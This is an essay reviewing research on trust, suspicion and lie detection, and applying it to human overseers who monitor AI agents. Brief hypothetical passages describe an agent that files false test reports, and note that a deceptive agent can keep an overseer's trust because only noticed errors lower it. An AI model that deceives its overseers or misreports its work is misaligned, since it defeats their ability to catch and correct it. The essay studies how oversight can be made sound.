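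When the judges described what they had paid attention to, the trusting ones more often mentioned fidgeting and tone of voice, which Carter and Weber regard as useful signs of deception based on earlier research. The judges gave these descriptions after making their judgements, so they reported what they remembered noticing, which may not be what influenced them.

Trusting judges caught more liars and did not wrongly accuse many fewer honest candidates, so they must have made more accusations overall. In this small group, people who thought well of others in general were, if anything, readier to call a particular person a liar, although trust had no significant relationship with the criterion, c, which measures bias toward judging people honest or dishonest.

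These estimates are all very uncertain because there were only 29 judges. Trust explained 24% of the variation in d′, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 53%. The result also depends on which liars the judges saw, since four people told all the lies. A judge who happened to find one or two of them easy to read might do worse with four others.

Some of the other research that Carter and Weber discuss fits their finding poorly. People high in Machiavellianism, a trait that involves emotional detachment and willingness to exploit others, tend to be low in generalized trust (the correlation was −0.51 in an unpublished sample of Carter and Weber's). If low trust makes people worse at detecting lies, Machiavellian people should be worse at it too, but a 1981 study by Geis and Moon found no difference. Carter and Weber use that study to argue that Machiavellian people are skilled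 at deceiving others rather than at reading them. The study is also some evidence against a strong link between trust and lie detection, though a small study could easily miss a modest difference.

### The failed replication

Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024) tested the claim again in *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*. They committed to their plan in advance, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result, and they tested the same idea without copying every detail of the original study. They also examined whether the prevalence of lies made a difference. Levine and colleagues found no relationship between generalized trust and accuracy at detecting deception.

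Accounts of the replication disagree about whether trust was related to truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest more often than the evidence warrants. According to the Carter and Weber entry in the FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of replication attempts on the website of the research organisation FORRT, trust predicted neither accuracy nor truth bias. But Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) report in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* that trusting people in the replication had a stronger truth bias.

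The atlas is probably right, because its wording reads like the replicators' own summary and Bertram and colleagues list the wrong co-authors for the replication. But Levine reviewed their article before publication and could have corrected a mistake about the result. If Bertram and colleagues are right, a trusting overseer would miss more bad actions and raise fewer false alarms. If the atlas is right, trust would make no detectable difference to either. Trusting people would not be better at detecting lies in either case.

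Other links between personality and lie detection have also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Catching the liar as a matter of justice* covers a study that linked belief in a just world to poorer detection of deception. Markowitz found no sign of this relationship among 176 undergraduates or among 352 members of the public.

### Whether trusting people believe more

Bertram and colleagues asked instead whether trusting people are more inclined to believe what they read. They ran three studies with 679 participants in total, measuring trust in one session and asking for judgements in a later one. In the first study, people judged 37 statements that a pilot group had found hard to identify as true or false, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". The second study presented the same statements in speech bubbles as the words of earlier participants, and asked whether each person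 was lying. In the third, people acted as jurors and judged ten short witness statements about thefts and traffic offences.

Trusting participants expected fewer people to lie to them, as they should if the questionnaires measured trust. But they were no more likely to believe the statements. In all three studies, each additional point on the seven-point scale of willingness to trust changed the odds of believing a statement by 2% or less.

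Bertram and colleagues separately measured how trustworthy people think others are, and found a slight trend in the opposite direction. In each study, the odds of believing a statement were about 4% or 5% lower for each additional point on this measure. None of these results is statistically significant alone, but combining them gives a p-value of about 0.02. The effect is tiny and nobody predicted it, so it may well be a fluke. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people with a high opinion of others will believe anything.

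The evidence that trust has no effect is weaker than it appears from some of the published figures. In the first study, Bertram and colleagues calculated that the data favoured no effect of willingness to trust by more than 1,000 to 1. But they had treated enormous effects as plausible beforehand, so a small effect would have looked much like none. When they assumed smaller effects in the second study, the data favoured no effect of willingness to trust by about 9 to 1, and were about evenly balanced on whether belief in others' trustworthiness had an effect.

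These studies measure how readily people disbelieve a statement when they have almost no evidence, not how well they detect lies. Participants saw a sentence or two, with no voice, face or record to examine, and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Their general opinion of other people should influence their judgement most when evidence is this scarce, but it had little or no effect.

### How much people differ at all

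Trust can predict skill at lie detection only if some people are more skilled than others. In a 2008 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo examined whether people differ in this skill. According to Law and colleagues, the analysis covered 247 samples, in which 12,704 people judged whether 6,060 others were lying or telling the truth.

If some judges are better than others, those who do well on one half of a test should do well on the other half. Researchers express this consistency as a reliability between 0 and 1, and usually want at least 0.7. Bond and DePaulo's estimate for skill at telling lies from truths was 0.22, and another method gave 0.13. The first method gave 0.75 for credulity, which is how often a judge believes people, whether or not they are honest. Judges who caught more liars were no better at recognising honest people.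 In signal detection terms, people have fairly stable criteria but hardly differ in sensitivity.

Carter and Weber's correlation of 0.53 between trust and overall accuracy therefore looks too high. An unreliable test weakens any correlation with it, because much of each person's score is luck. Even if trust were the only thing that made someone a good lie detector, the average correlation with Carter and Weber's trust questionnaire would be about 0.42 for a test with a reliability of 0.22, and about 0.32 for one with a reliability of 0.13. Chance is a more likely explanation for the higher figure than an unusually good test. They chose recordings with many substantial lies, which may have helped separate skilled judges from unskilled ones, but they used only eight interviews, and shorter tests tend to be less reliable.

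Maureen O'Sullivan, who had argued for years that a few people are exceptionally good at detecting lies, objected to Bond and DePaulo's conclusion, as did Pigott and Wu. Bond and DePaulo (2008) replied to both objections in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*. Law and colleagues mention members of the US Secret Service, some police officers and clinical psychologists among those who have beaten chance in particular studies, but add that critics attribute such results to flaws in statistics or method. If thousands of people take a short test, a few will get excellent scores by luck.

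A meta-analysis could easily miss a very small number of experts. Suppose one judge in 1,000 is right 90% of the time and everyone else is right the usual 54% of the time. The standard deviation of ability would be only about 1 percentage point, which is very hard to distinguish from no variation. O'Sullivan could therefore be right about experts even if Bond and DePaulo are right about nearly everyone else. But the existence of a few experts would not support the argument for trust, which depends on ordinary trusting people being noticeably better at detecting lies than ordinary suspicious people.

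Law and colleagues suspected that understanding a speaker's words might hide differences in how well people read voices and faces, so they had 126 English speakers judge people speaking German. They then gave a similar test to 117 native German speakers. Judges within each group did not differ meaningfully in ability, and the outcome depended more on the speaker than on the judge.

Wright and colleagues accept that people hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, but only in the kinds of test researchers have used. In many of these, a judge watches a stranger on video and cannot ask a question or check a fact. People might differ more when they can investigate. This point is fair and relevant to overseers, who can often open a file or run a test. But Carter and Weber's judges could not investigate either, so a claim that trusting people have an advantage when they can investigate would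 need separate evidence.

### Which premises survive

The premise that trusting people enter risky dealings more often is well supported. Bertram and colleagues cite research in which trusting people were more willing to share personal information early in a relationship, while suspicious people held back resources and avoided depending on others. This is unsurprising, since some trust questionnaires ask people more or less directly whether they take such risks.

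It is much less certain that these dealings teach people the signs of bad faith. Carter and Weber describe research by Kelley and Stahelski in which competitive people assumed that everyone else was competitive and provoked competition by acting on that assumption. Cooperative people met both cooperative and competitive partners and adjusted to each. This supports the idea that suspicion can stop people from learning about others. But a trusting person learns from deception only after discovering it, and the most skilful liars are the least likely to be found out. Trusting people may also learn facts about particular partners, such as which supplier pads invoices, rather than signs that liars share.

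The premise that the skill carries over to strangers has the weakest support. Hashimoto and colleagues found some evidence for it among students playing a game, but in lie detection the evidence comes mainly from 29 judges and four liars. A registered replication failed, and a large body of research finds that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies. The same evidence weakens the rival account, because if hardly anyone reads strangers well, skill at reading them cannot explain why many people trust strangers.

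An employer therefore has little reason to use a trust questionnaire to find overseers who are good lie detectors, or to reject trusting applicants as easy to fool. The students who voted for Colleen may have been right that she would accuse more people, but they had no good reason to expect her to accuse the right people more often than Sue would.

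## What suspicion does to lie detection

Most people are poor at detecting lies, whether or not they are trusting. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or special equipment and had to decide on the spot. On average they were right 54% of the time, in experiments where guessing usually scores about 50%. Two years later, Bond and DePaulo concluded that judges hardly differ in this skill.

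They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. If a correctly identified lie counts as a hit, their hit rate was 47% and their false-alarm rate was 39%, which gives a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about 0.18. This means they could barely tell lies from truths and leaned slightly towards believing.

This truth bias makes people more accurate at judging truths than lies, a gap researchers call the veracity effect. Suspicion would improve detection only if it raised d′, the ability to tell lies from truths. It might just move c, the threshold for judging a statement to be a lie.

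### Believing by default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, developed truth-default theory to explain why people miss so many lies. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people normally believe what others tell them without considering that it might be false, and that they start weighing the evidence only after something triggers doubt. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) lists the theory's main triggers, which can come long after the lie. They include an apparent motive to lie, behaviour that people associate with lying, a contradiction, a clash with something the listener knows, and a warning from somebody else.

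Experimenters who ask people whether a speaker is lying prompt them to think about deception, and the 47% figure describes people who have been prompted this way. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) argues that people without such a prompt detect almost no lies. For example, psychologists often have an assistant pose as a fellow participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it. An overseer who isn't thinking about deception might do just as badly, though they would also make hardly any false accusations.

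Levine originally put truth bias down to lazy thinking but now considers it useful. Communication would break down if people doubted everything, and most people are honest most of the time, though an occasional liar goes undetected. In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine applies the theory to people who use AI, starting with students who used references that an AI system had made up. People do not think to check unless something prompts them to.

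### What overall accuracy hides

The Park–Levine formula, which Hee Sun Park and Levine published in 2001, shows how well believing by default can pay:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Suppose that 95% of statements are true. A judge with the average accuracy from the meta-analysis, 61% on truths and 47% on lies, would be right about 60% of the time (0.95 × 61% + 0.05 × 47%). A more suspicious judge with the two figures reversed would be right about 48% of the time. Both would score 54% in a test with equal numbers of truths and lies, and their d′ is the same, so the suspicious judge is no worse at telling lies from truths.

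The table shows how these judges would handle 2,000 statements, 100 of them lies, and compares them with people who believe or reject everything.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Lies caught (of 100) | Truths wrongly rejected (of 1,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 60% | 47 | 741 |
| Suspicious | 48% | 61 | 1,007 |
| Rejects everything | 5% | 100 | 1,900 |

Overall accuracy again ranks the judge who catches no lies first, so it is the wrong measure when missing a lie does serious harm. The suspicious judge catches 14 more lies than the average judge but rejects 266 more truths, or 19 for each additional lie caught. The suspicious judge is therefore better than the average judge if missing a lie is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a truth.

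But neither judge is much use. Believing everything does less harm than either of them if a missed lie is less than about 16 times as bad as a false accusation, and rejecting everything does less harm if it is more than about 23 times as bad. When people are this bad at telling lies from truth, their judgement beats a blanket rule only in a narrow range of cases, and making them more or less suspicious barely helps.

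### Experiments that induce suspicion

In a 1990 experiment with 107 unmarried couples, McCornack and Levine tested whether suspicion helps people detect a partner's lies. Under certain conditions, people were substantially more accurate after the researchers made them suspicious. How suspicious people generally were also affected their accuracy. But Levine recalls that even the most suspicious group remained truth-biased. One interpretation was that both too much and too little suspicion make people less accurate.

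Levine changed his mind after Park suggested looking at truths and lies separately. In 2011, Kim and Levine induced three levels of suspicion in an experiment with 91 people, who watched recorded interviews in which the speakers denied cheating. As Levine summarises the results, suspicion made people more accurate about lies and less accurate about truths, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The results did not fit very well with the idea that there is an ideal amount of suspicion.

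A change of criterion would produce this pattern. If suspicion moved the average judge from 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies to 54% on both, c would fall from 0.18 to zero while d′ stayed at 0.2. With only 91 participants, though, Kim and Levine could easily have missed a small change in d′.

Suspicion also reduced truth bias in other experiments, but its effect on accuracy varied. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) reviews several that found little or no effect on accuracy. In a 1994 experiment, suspicion made experts less accurate but did not affect novices. In a 1999 experiment, suspicion improved accuracy on lies, while accuracy on truths was highest at a moderate level of suspicion. Stel and colleagues point out that some researchers may have found no effect because they averaged accuracy on truths and lies. Averaging would hide opposite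 changes in the two, but not a substantial improvement in the ability to tell them apart.

### Distrust and the squinting experiments

Stel and colleagues thought that distrust might harm lie detection more than suspicion does. They showed 93 students eight short videos of people denying that they had stolen $100. Half of the speakers were lying. Some students had to squint while they watched, which was meant to make them distrustful, and the others had to open their eyes wide, to make them trusting. In a pilot study with 24 people, those who squinted rated strangers in pictures as less trustworthy.

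The wide-eyed students rated liars as more deceitful than honest speakers, by 4.22 to 3.27 on a seven-point scale. The squinting students rated honest speakers as more deceitful than liars, by 4.15 to 3.27. The two groups' average ratings were almost identical, so squinting had not made students more inclined to accuse people in general, but it seemed to have reversed their judgement of who was lying.

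In a second experiment, 54 students each watched one silent clip. As before, those who squinted rated honest speakers as more deceitful than liars, by 5.31 to 3.19. Neither students who opened their eyes wide nor those given no instructions about their eyes could tell liars from honest speakers, so the benefit of trust did not reappear. When explaining their judgements, students who squinted cited more false signs of lying, such as looking away, for honest speakers than for liars. Stel and colleagues concluded that distrust makes people think more deliberately and rely on mistaken beliefs about how liars behave.

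Levine doubted this explanation because looking away is unrelated to whether someone is lying. People who rely on it should perform at about chance, but the squinting students did much worse. In an earlier experiment, people trained to look for the wrong signs had not scored below chance. Levine thought unusual speakers were a more plausible cause. Some honest people look shifty and some liars look sincere, and a study with few speakers can easily include too many of them.

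In their reply, *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) argued that earlier experiments were a poor comparison because they had induced either suspicion, which is not the same as distrust, or nothing at all. They added that one of their false signs really was misleading. People tend to think liars move their hands more, but liars actually move them less, and 28% of participants in the second experiment had mentioned hand movements.

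Levine seems right that false signs cannot explain the result. Accounting for them reduced the effect in the second experiment by only about a fifth, and students who had already decided that a speaker was lying may have said the speaker looked away to justify that judgment. But unusual speakers don't explain the first experiment either, because both groups watched the same eight people and reached opposite conclusions. The difference was also far too large to be due to chance in how students were assigned to groups.

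It would still be surprising if narrowing one's eyes had such a large effect, and the second experiment had only about nine students for each combination of instruction and speaker type. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, distrust is worse than a simple change in how readily people call someone a liar, because it makes them accuse the wrong speakers.

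### Adjusting to how common lies are

The psychologist Chris Street disagrees that people believe by default. Street (2015) argues in *ALIED*, short for "adaptive lie detector", that people judge a statement by evidence about it when that evidence is good, such as a confession. Otherwise, they rely on what they know about the situation, such as how often salespeople lie to them. Truth bias then reflects a sensible guess, because most people tell the truth. Where most people lie, the same method should produce a bias towards disbelief, as it seems to among police officers who expect suspects to lie.

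Street also objects that truth-default theory has an open-ended list of triggers. If anything that makes a person doubt a statement counts as a trigger, it is hard to see what evidence could refute the theory. People can also judge a statement to be a lie as quickly and easily as they can judge it to be true, which is odd if belief comes automatically and doubt takes extra work.

Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015) tested the adaptive account in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, using 80 participants and an invented trivia game whose supposed players had all denied cheating. Participants first learned how often players who showed each of four behaviours, such as speaking in a higher-pitched voice, had told the truth. The researchers then told some participants that the game was easy, so few players had needed to cheat, and told the others it was hard.

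When a behaviour was useless as evidence, participants believed 67% of the denials if they thought the game was easy and 41% if they thought it was hard. The difference shrank as the behaviour became more informative. This is roughly how people should combine evidence with prior expectations under Bayes' rule. However, participants had practised 40 times with each behaviour and found out after every attempt whether they were right, which is clearer feedback than most overseers get.

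People adjusted less well when they watched real speakers. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson (2014) told different groups that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be honest, and had participants indicate continuously whether they believed each speaker. These expectations affected their early opinions, but every group became truth-biased as the statement went on. In their final judgements, people who expected mostly lies did not lean towards disbelief. A warning that lies are common may therefore wear off before the speaker finishes.

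The adaptive account also implies that a trusting disposition should matter most when people have little evidence, because they are then supposed to fall back on general beliefs such as "people are fundamentally honest." Yet in the three studies in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, trusting people were no more likely than others to believe statements about which they had almost no evidence. Perhaps people rely more on what they know about a particular situation than on their opinion of people in general. If so, telling overseers how often a certain kind of request turns out to be harmful could influence them more than their disposition does.

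Both theories explain why it is usually better to believe people, but neither implies that it always is. Levine accepts that suspicion is useful where deception is common or especially harmful, and recommends being suspicious selectively. Selective suspicion is difficult for an overseer whose cases are mostly harmless but occasionally disastrous.

### Facts instead of demeanour

Judges in a typical experiment have little information except demeanour, the overall impression that a speaker makes. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, argues that demeanour misleads people because many honest speakers seem dishonest and many liars seem sincere. Levine, for example, has no visual memory and so can't describe a real event in visual detail. A listener who thinks that vague descriptions are a sign of lying would mistake Levine's true accounts for lies, whether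 the listener was suspicious or trusting.

Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, suggests that people beat chance because a few liars are transparent, while nearly everyone else lies well. If judges always caught the transparent liars and guessed at random otherwise, about one liar in six would have to be transparent for judges to score 54%. Simple verbal signs of lying are no more promising than demeanour. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, report that researchers agree nobody has demonstrated any sign of this kind that people can detect.

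People detect lies much better when they can compare what a speaker says with what they already know. Checking whether the details in an alibi fit the known facts can be more informative than counting them. Sánchez and colleagues describe eight experiments by Blair and others in which people who saw only the speaker's behaviour were right 57% of the time. Those who also had relevant background information, such as facts about the crime, were right 75% of the time.

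If the judges were equally accurate on truths and lies, d′ rose from about 0.35 to 1.35. A judge with 75% accuracy on both would catch 75 of the lies in the table's 2,000 statements and wrongly reject 475 truths. The suspicious judge catches only 61 lies and wrongly rejects more than twice as many truths.

Watching the speaker can even make people worse at detecting lies. In an experiment by Bond and others that Sánchez and colleagues also describe, people who saw only a speaker's behaviour were right 51% of the time, while those who knew only whether the speaker had an incentive to lie were right 97% of the time. People who had both were right 76% of the time, so seeing the speaker led many of them to ignore a better clue.

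These figures are higher than an overseer should expect, because the experimenters had already found the useful information and given it to the participants. In the experiment by Bond and others, knowing a person's incentive was enough to tell whether they were lying, whereas outside the experiment people often have a motive to lie and still tell the truth. Street also notes that background facts helped in the experiments by Blair and others only when the researchers encouraged participants to pay attention to them.

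Questioning a speaker may also help, depending on the questions. According to Levine, merely seeing someone answer questions makes observers more likely to believe that person but no more accurate. In Levine's *Deception detection and question effects* (2023), 81 South Korean students judged interviews with Americans. Their accuracy was around 30% with some types of question and as high as 65% with others. An overseer who asks for an explanation and gets a fluent answer could therefore become more confident without learning anything. Levine advises investigating before the interview, asking questions whose answers can be checked, and then checking them.

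### Whether high stakes help

ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (2016), think people are better at detecting lies than the usual 54% suggests. They argue that people notice lies unconsciously but hesitate to say so, because calling someone a liar can damage a relationship or the accuser's own reputation. The knowledge becomes conscious when being deceived would be worse than making an accusation. On this view, raising the stakes should improve d′, and so should making it easier to accuse people.

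Ten Brinke and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of a group did not notice a traitor while they were working together. After the group broke up and they learned that there had been a traitor, their accuracy in identifying that person reached 66%. Ten Brinke and colleagues infer that people could use what they had unconsciously noticed once accusing someone no longer threatened the group. But participants had also just learned that somebody had deceived them, which would trigger doubt according to Levine's theory and change their expectations according to Street's.

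Much of the remaining evidence covers only how many lies people caught. People reminded of their own death and of the importance of honesty caught 58% of lies, compared with 49% for people reminded only of honesty. The first group may simply have been readier to call any statement a lie, which we can't rule out without knowing how many truths they rejected. Ten Brinke and colleagues themselves expect that changing the stakes would also change people's readiness to accuse, and they recommend studying this.

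The case for unconscious detection has weakened too. Ten Brinke and colleagues cite research in which people were better at detecting lies after a distraction kept them from thinking about their answer. Stel and colleagues report that this effect did not appear in a larger replication. They also cite a meta-analysis in which most indirect measures of detection, such as asking whether a speaker seems to be thinking hard, did no better than asking directly whether the speaker is lying.

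It is also unclear whether high stakes improve lie detection at all. ten Brinke and colleagues list 14 conditions that should make being deceived seem more dangerous and therefore improve detection, including hunger, poverty and having a gun pointed at one's face, but they cite a test of only one, a tendency to be anxious. In another study they describe, people who believed that detecting lies showed intelligence and would earn a reward were right 46% of the time, compared with 60% for people who thought the task was unimportant. High stakes also affect speakers. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so honest people with a lot to lose may attract more false accusations.

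However, people probably keep some doubts to themselves to avoid an awkward accusation. An overseer who can raise a concern without offending anyone would probably report more of those doubts. They would then catch more lies even if their d′ stayed the same, but also raise more false alarms.

### Attitude and search

In most of these experiments, suspicious participants judge whether someone is lying from a recording alone and can't look for more evidence. The experiments therefore mainly test the effect of a suspicious attitude, which mostly changes how many people a participant accuses. They are weak evidence about what a suspicious overseer would do with access to an AI system's records.

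Sánchez and colleagues studied people who could investigate. For ten weeks, participants filled in a survey whenever they thought they had detected a lie. When they had been suspicious beforehand, they looked for outside information and watched the other person's behaviour, but the outside information was more useful. Many other lies came to light before the participant suspected anything. Participants may have been wrong about some of the lies they reported, and the survey could not include any that they missed.

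Suspicion can therefore lead people to evidence, but it also leads them to study demeanour, and sometimes the evidence turns up without any suspicion. Sánchez and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students recalled how they had discovered a lie. Most had relied on other people, physical evidence, their own knowledge or a confession, often hours or even months after the lie. An auditor can wait for such evidence, but someone approving an action usually has to decide before it appears.

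If truth-default theory is right, overseers won't look for evidence unless something prompts them. Either a suspicious disposition or a routine could prompt them. An overseer who compares every reported test result with the log will find a false one even when they suspect nothing. A suspicious disposition helps more where nobody has thought to require a check, if the overseer then looks for evidence.

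## Relying on machines too much and too little

Engineers and psychologists who study automation argue that operators should match their trust to what the system can do, rather than be habitually trusting or suspicious.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

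An overseer misuses an agent by repeatedly approving its bad changes, and disuses it by repeatedly sending back good work. A single mistake isn't enough to show either. Lee and See point out that relying on imperfect automation can be the right choice even though it will sometimes turn out badly, because monitoring takes time and effort.

Parasuraman and Riley also blame designers and managers who automate tasks without considering the people involved and leave the operator with whatever duties remain. They argue that this can encourage both misuse and disuse. An overseer's bad decisions may therefore come from a badly designed job rather than from too much or too little trust.

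### Matching trust to the system

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and also changes the program's database. Tests make up 90% of its work, and database changes the other 10%. One in 100 of the tests is bad, compared with one in five of the database changes, so about 97% of its work is good. An overseer who applies that overall rate to both kinds of work is well calibrated to the agent as a whole, but expects about 3 bad database changes in 100 when there are 20.

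This overseer lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means trusting each function of a system according to how well it performs. Temporal specificity means that trust keeps up with changes over time or between situations. If an update on Tuesday makes the agent worse at database changes, an overseer with low temporal specificity will on Wednesday still judge it by last month's average.

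Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how much trust varies when capability varies. An overseer who expects 98% of the tests and 95% of the database changes to be good has ranked them correctly, but the resolution is poor because a large difference in quality has produced only a small difference in trust.

These distinctions affect how readily the overseer should object. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 1.5, and missing a bad item is 20 times as bad as flagging a good one. The best threshold is then about 1.8 for tests and −0.3 for database changes. The overseer would wrongly flag about 3% of the good tests and 63% of the good database changes, and so would seem trusting with tests and suspicious with database changes. If they used a single threshold suited to the agent's average performance, they would catch 66% of the bad database changes instead of 97%.

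Calibration therefore helps an overseer choose a threshold, but it does not raise d′. An overseer who knows that one database change in five is bad can use that rate to decide how readily to reject changes, but is no better at telling which ones are bad.

People can, to some extent, adjust their trust to each machine. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those controllers were separate devices. A single agent that is good at tests and bad at databases may describe both kinds of work with equal confidence, which could make it harder for overseers to trust its tests more than its database work.

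### How trust changes with experience

In a later review, also called *Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) examined 127 studies and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture and personality. Situational trust depends on factors such as the task, workload, perceived risk and the person's mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, either beforehand or from using it.

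Situational trust can vary a good deal with how much freedom the system has. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people consider three AI advisers that had responded to everyday moral dilemmas. Participants turned down all three 12% of the time when the task was to consult an adviser, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so what people said they would allow may differ from what they approve at work.

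According to Lee and See, a person's disposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as the person gets to know the system. But they also explain how a small initial difference in trust can grow. An operator who trusts a controller just enough to switch it on sees it work and comes to trust it more, while one who trusts it slightly less keeps manual control and never sees what it can do. Similarly, an overseer who keeps refusing an agent's actions could fail to learn what the agent can do. Trust can also grow without good reason, because operators may watch a trusted system less often and so miss its occasional faults.

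Some evidence suggests that people who expect machines to be trustworthy are better at adjusting their trust. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more strongly to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it got better or worse. Higher initial trust cannot easily explain this, because it should have weakened their response when the aid improved.

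However, the difference disappeared when the researchers changed what participants believed caused the aid's errors. Explaining why a system fails might therefore help as much as hiring people who trust machines. The result also concerns changes in participants' trust, not how well they found weapons.

Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that measured how many automation failures people detected. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See call this result unexpected. Without the false-alarm rates, though, the two groups could have differed only in their criterion, meaning how readily they reported a failure.

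Bad experiences usually affect trust more than good ones. Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour affects trust disproportionately, and that trust takes time to recover after a fault. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an automated aid's failures changed people's trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did.

An aid's errors on easy cases are especially damaging. When an aid misses targets that people can easily spot themselves, people start to disagree with it on difficult cases too. They then perform worse overall than people whose aid makes mistakes only on difficult cases.

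This reaction makes sense with a human colleague, because someone who fails at easy work will usually fail at hard work. But it could mislead the overseer of an AI agent, which may be good at some tasks people find hard and bad at others they find easy. It also favours a deceptive agent over a clumsy one, since only errors the overseer notices can reduce trust.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

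An overseer who objects readily will often raise false alarms, and so will an automated monitor with a low threshold. People who have to respond to too many false alarms tend to ignore true ones or respond to them late, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) explains that the problem gets worse when hazards are rare. It cites 1985 research suggesting that a person with an automated alarm may outperform a person alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Parasuraman and Riley also name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say that designers often set alarms without considering how rare the hazard is.

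The cry-wolf effect limits what an employer can gain from suspicious overseers. In the example of 10,000 actions, the suspicious overseer caught about 7 of the 10 harmful ones and the trusting overseer caught about 3, but only 0.4% of the suspicious overseer's flags were correct. Suppose a colleague investigates every flag from the trusting overseer but, tired of false alarms, investigates only a random share of the suspicious overseer's flags. If that share falls below about 45%, the suspicious overseer's flags will stop fewer harmful actions than the trusting overseer's.

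Evidence from air traffic control is less discouraging. Controllers receive an automated conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data for 497 of these alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. They often acted before the alert, which suggests they were watching the aircraft and did not depend on the alert. The same group notes in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009) that false alarms do cause the cry-wolf effect in health care and systems monitoring.

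The overseer of an AI system probably has less protection than these controllers. An overseer who gets an alert about an agent they haven't been following has no independent view of what it was doing. Also, more than half of the 497 alerts were true, whereas at least 97% of the flags in the example were wrong.

Some air traffic systems do much worse than a 47% false-alert rate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum-altitude warnings in en route control, which handles aircraft between airports, were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system were false. The share of true alerts, 0.6%, was about as low as the suspicious overseer's share of correct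 flags. The absence of a cry-wolf effect at 47% gives little reassurance that there would be none above 99%.

People's beliefs about an alarm also affect how they respond to it. Lee and See describe research in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the delay. An employer could keep people responsive by misleading them in this way, but their trust in the alarm would then be less accurate.

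### Trust and wrong advice

If trust should match the system, we would expect people who trust it too much to accept more of its wrong advice, and people who trust it too little to reject more of its correct advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, checked this in a preliminary study before testing ways to correct misplaced trust. Sixty participants with university degrees answered two-option school science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms.

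For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw what a simulated AI assistant predicted and how confident it was, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Srinivasan and Thomason compared this rating with what the participant did on the next problem, if the participant's first answer to that problem differed from the assistant's.

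Doctors switched to 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and to 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% when it was higher. The pattern was the same for the science questions, whether the assistant reported its confidence accurately or was overconfident. Across the three settings, trust correlated with accepting wrong advice at 0.50 to 0.78, and with rejecting correct advice at −0.74 to −0.90.

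These correlations would probably be much weaker for individual people or decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions that followed the same trust rating and correlated the results for each rating, which removes most of the variation. They also measured trust rather than assigning it, so something else could have influenced both trust and reliance. For example, participants who found the problems hard may have trusted the assistant more and also been more willing to abandon their own answers.

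The doctors' figures suggest a change in criterion more than in sensitivity. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis counts here as a hit, and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm. At lower trust, doctors rejected 92% of wrong diagnoses and 68% of correct ones, for a d′ of about 0.94. At higher trust, they rejected 74% and 40%, for a d′ of about 0.90. This calculation is rough because the figures for wrong diagnoses compare high trust with everything else, while those for correct diagnoses compare low trust with everything else. But it gives no sign that either attitude made doctors better at telling good advice from bad.

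The study also provides little evidence about disposition, because it measured trust that rose and fell as participants used the assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier research in which a person's propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI assistance.

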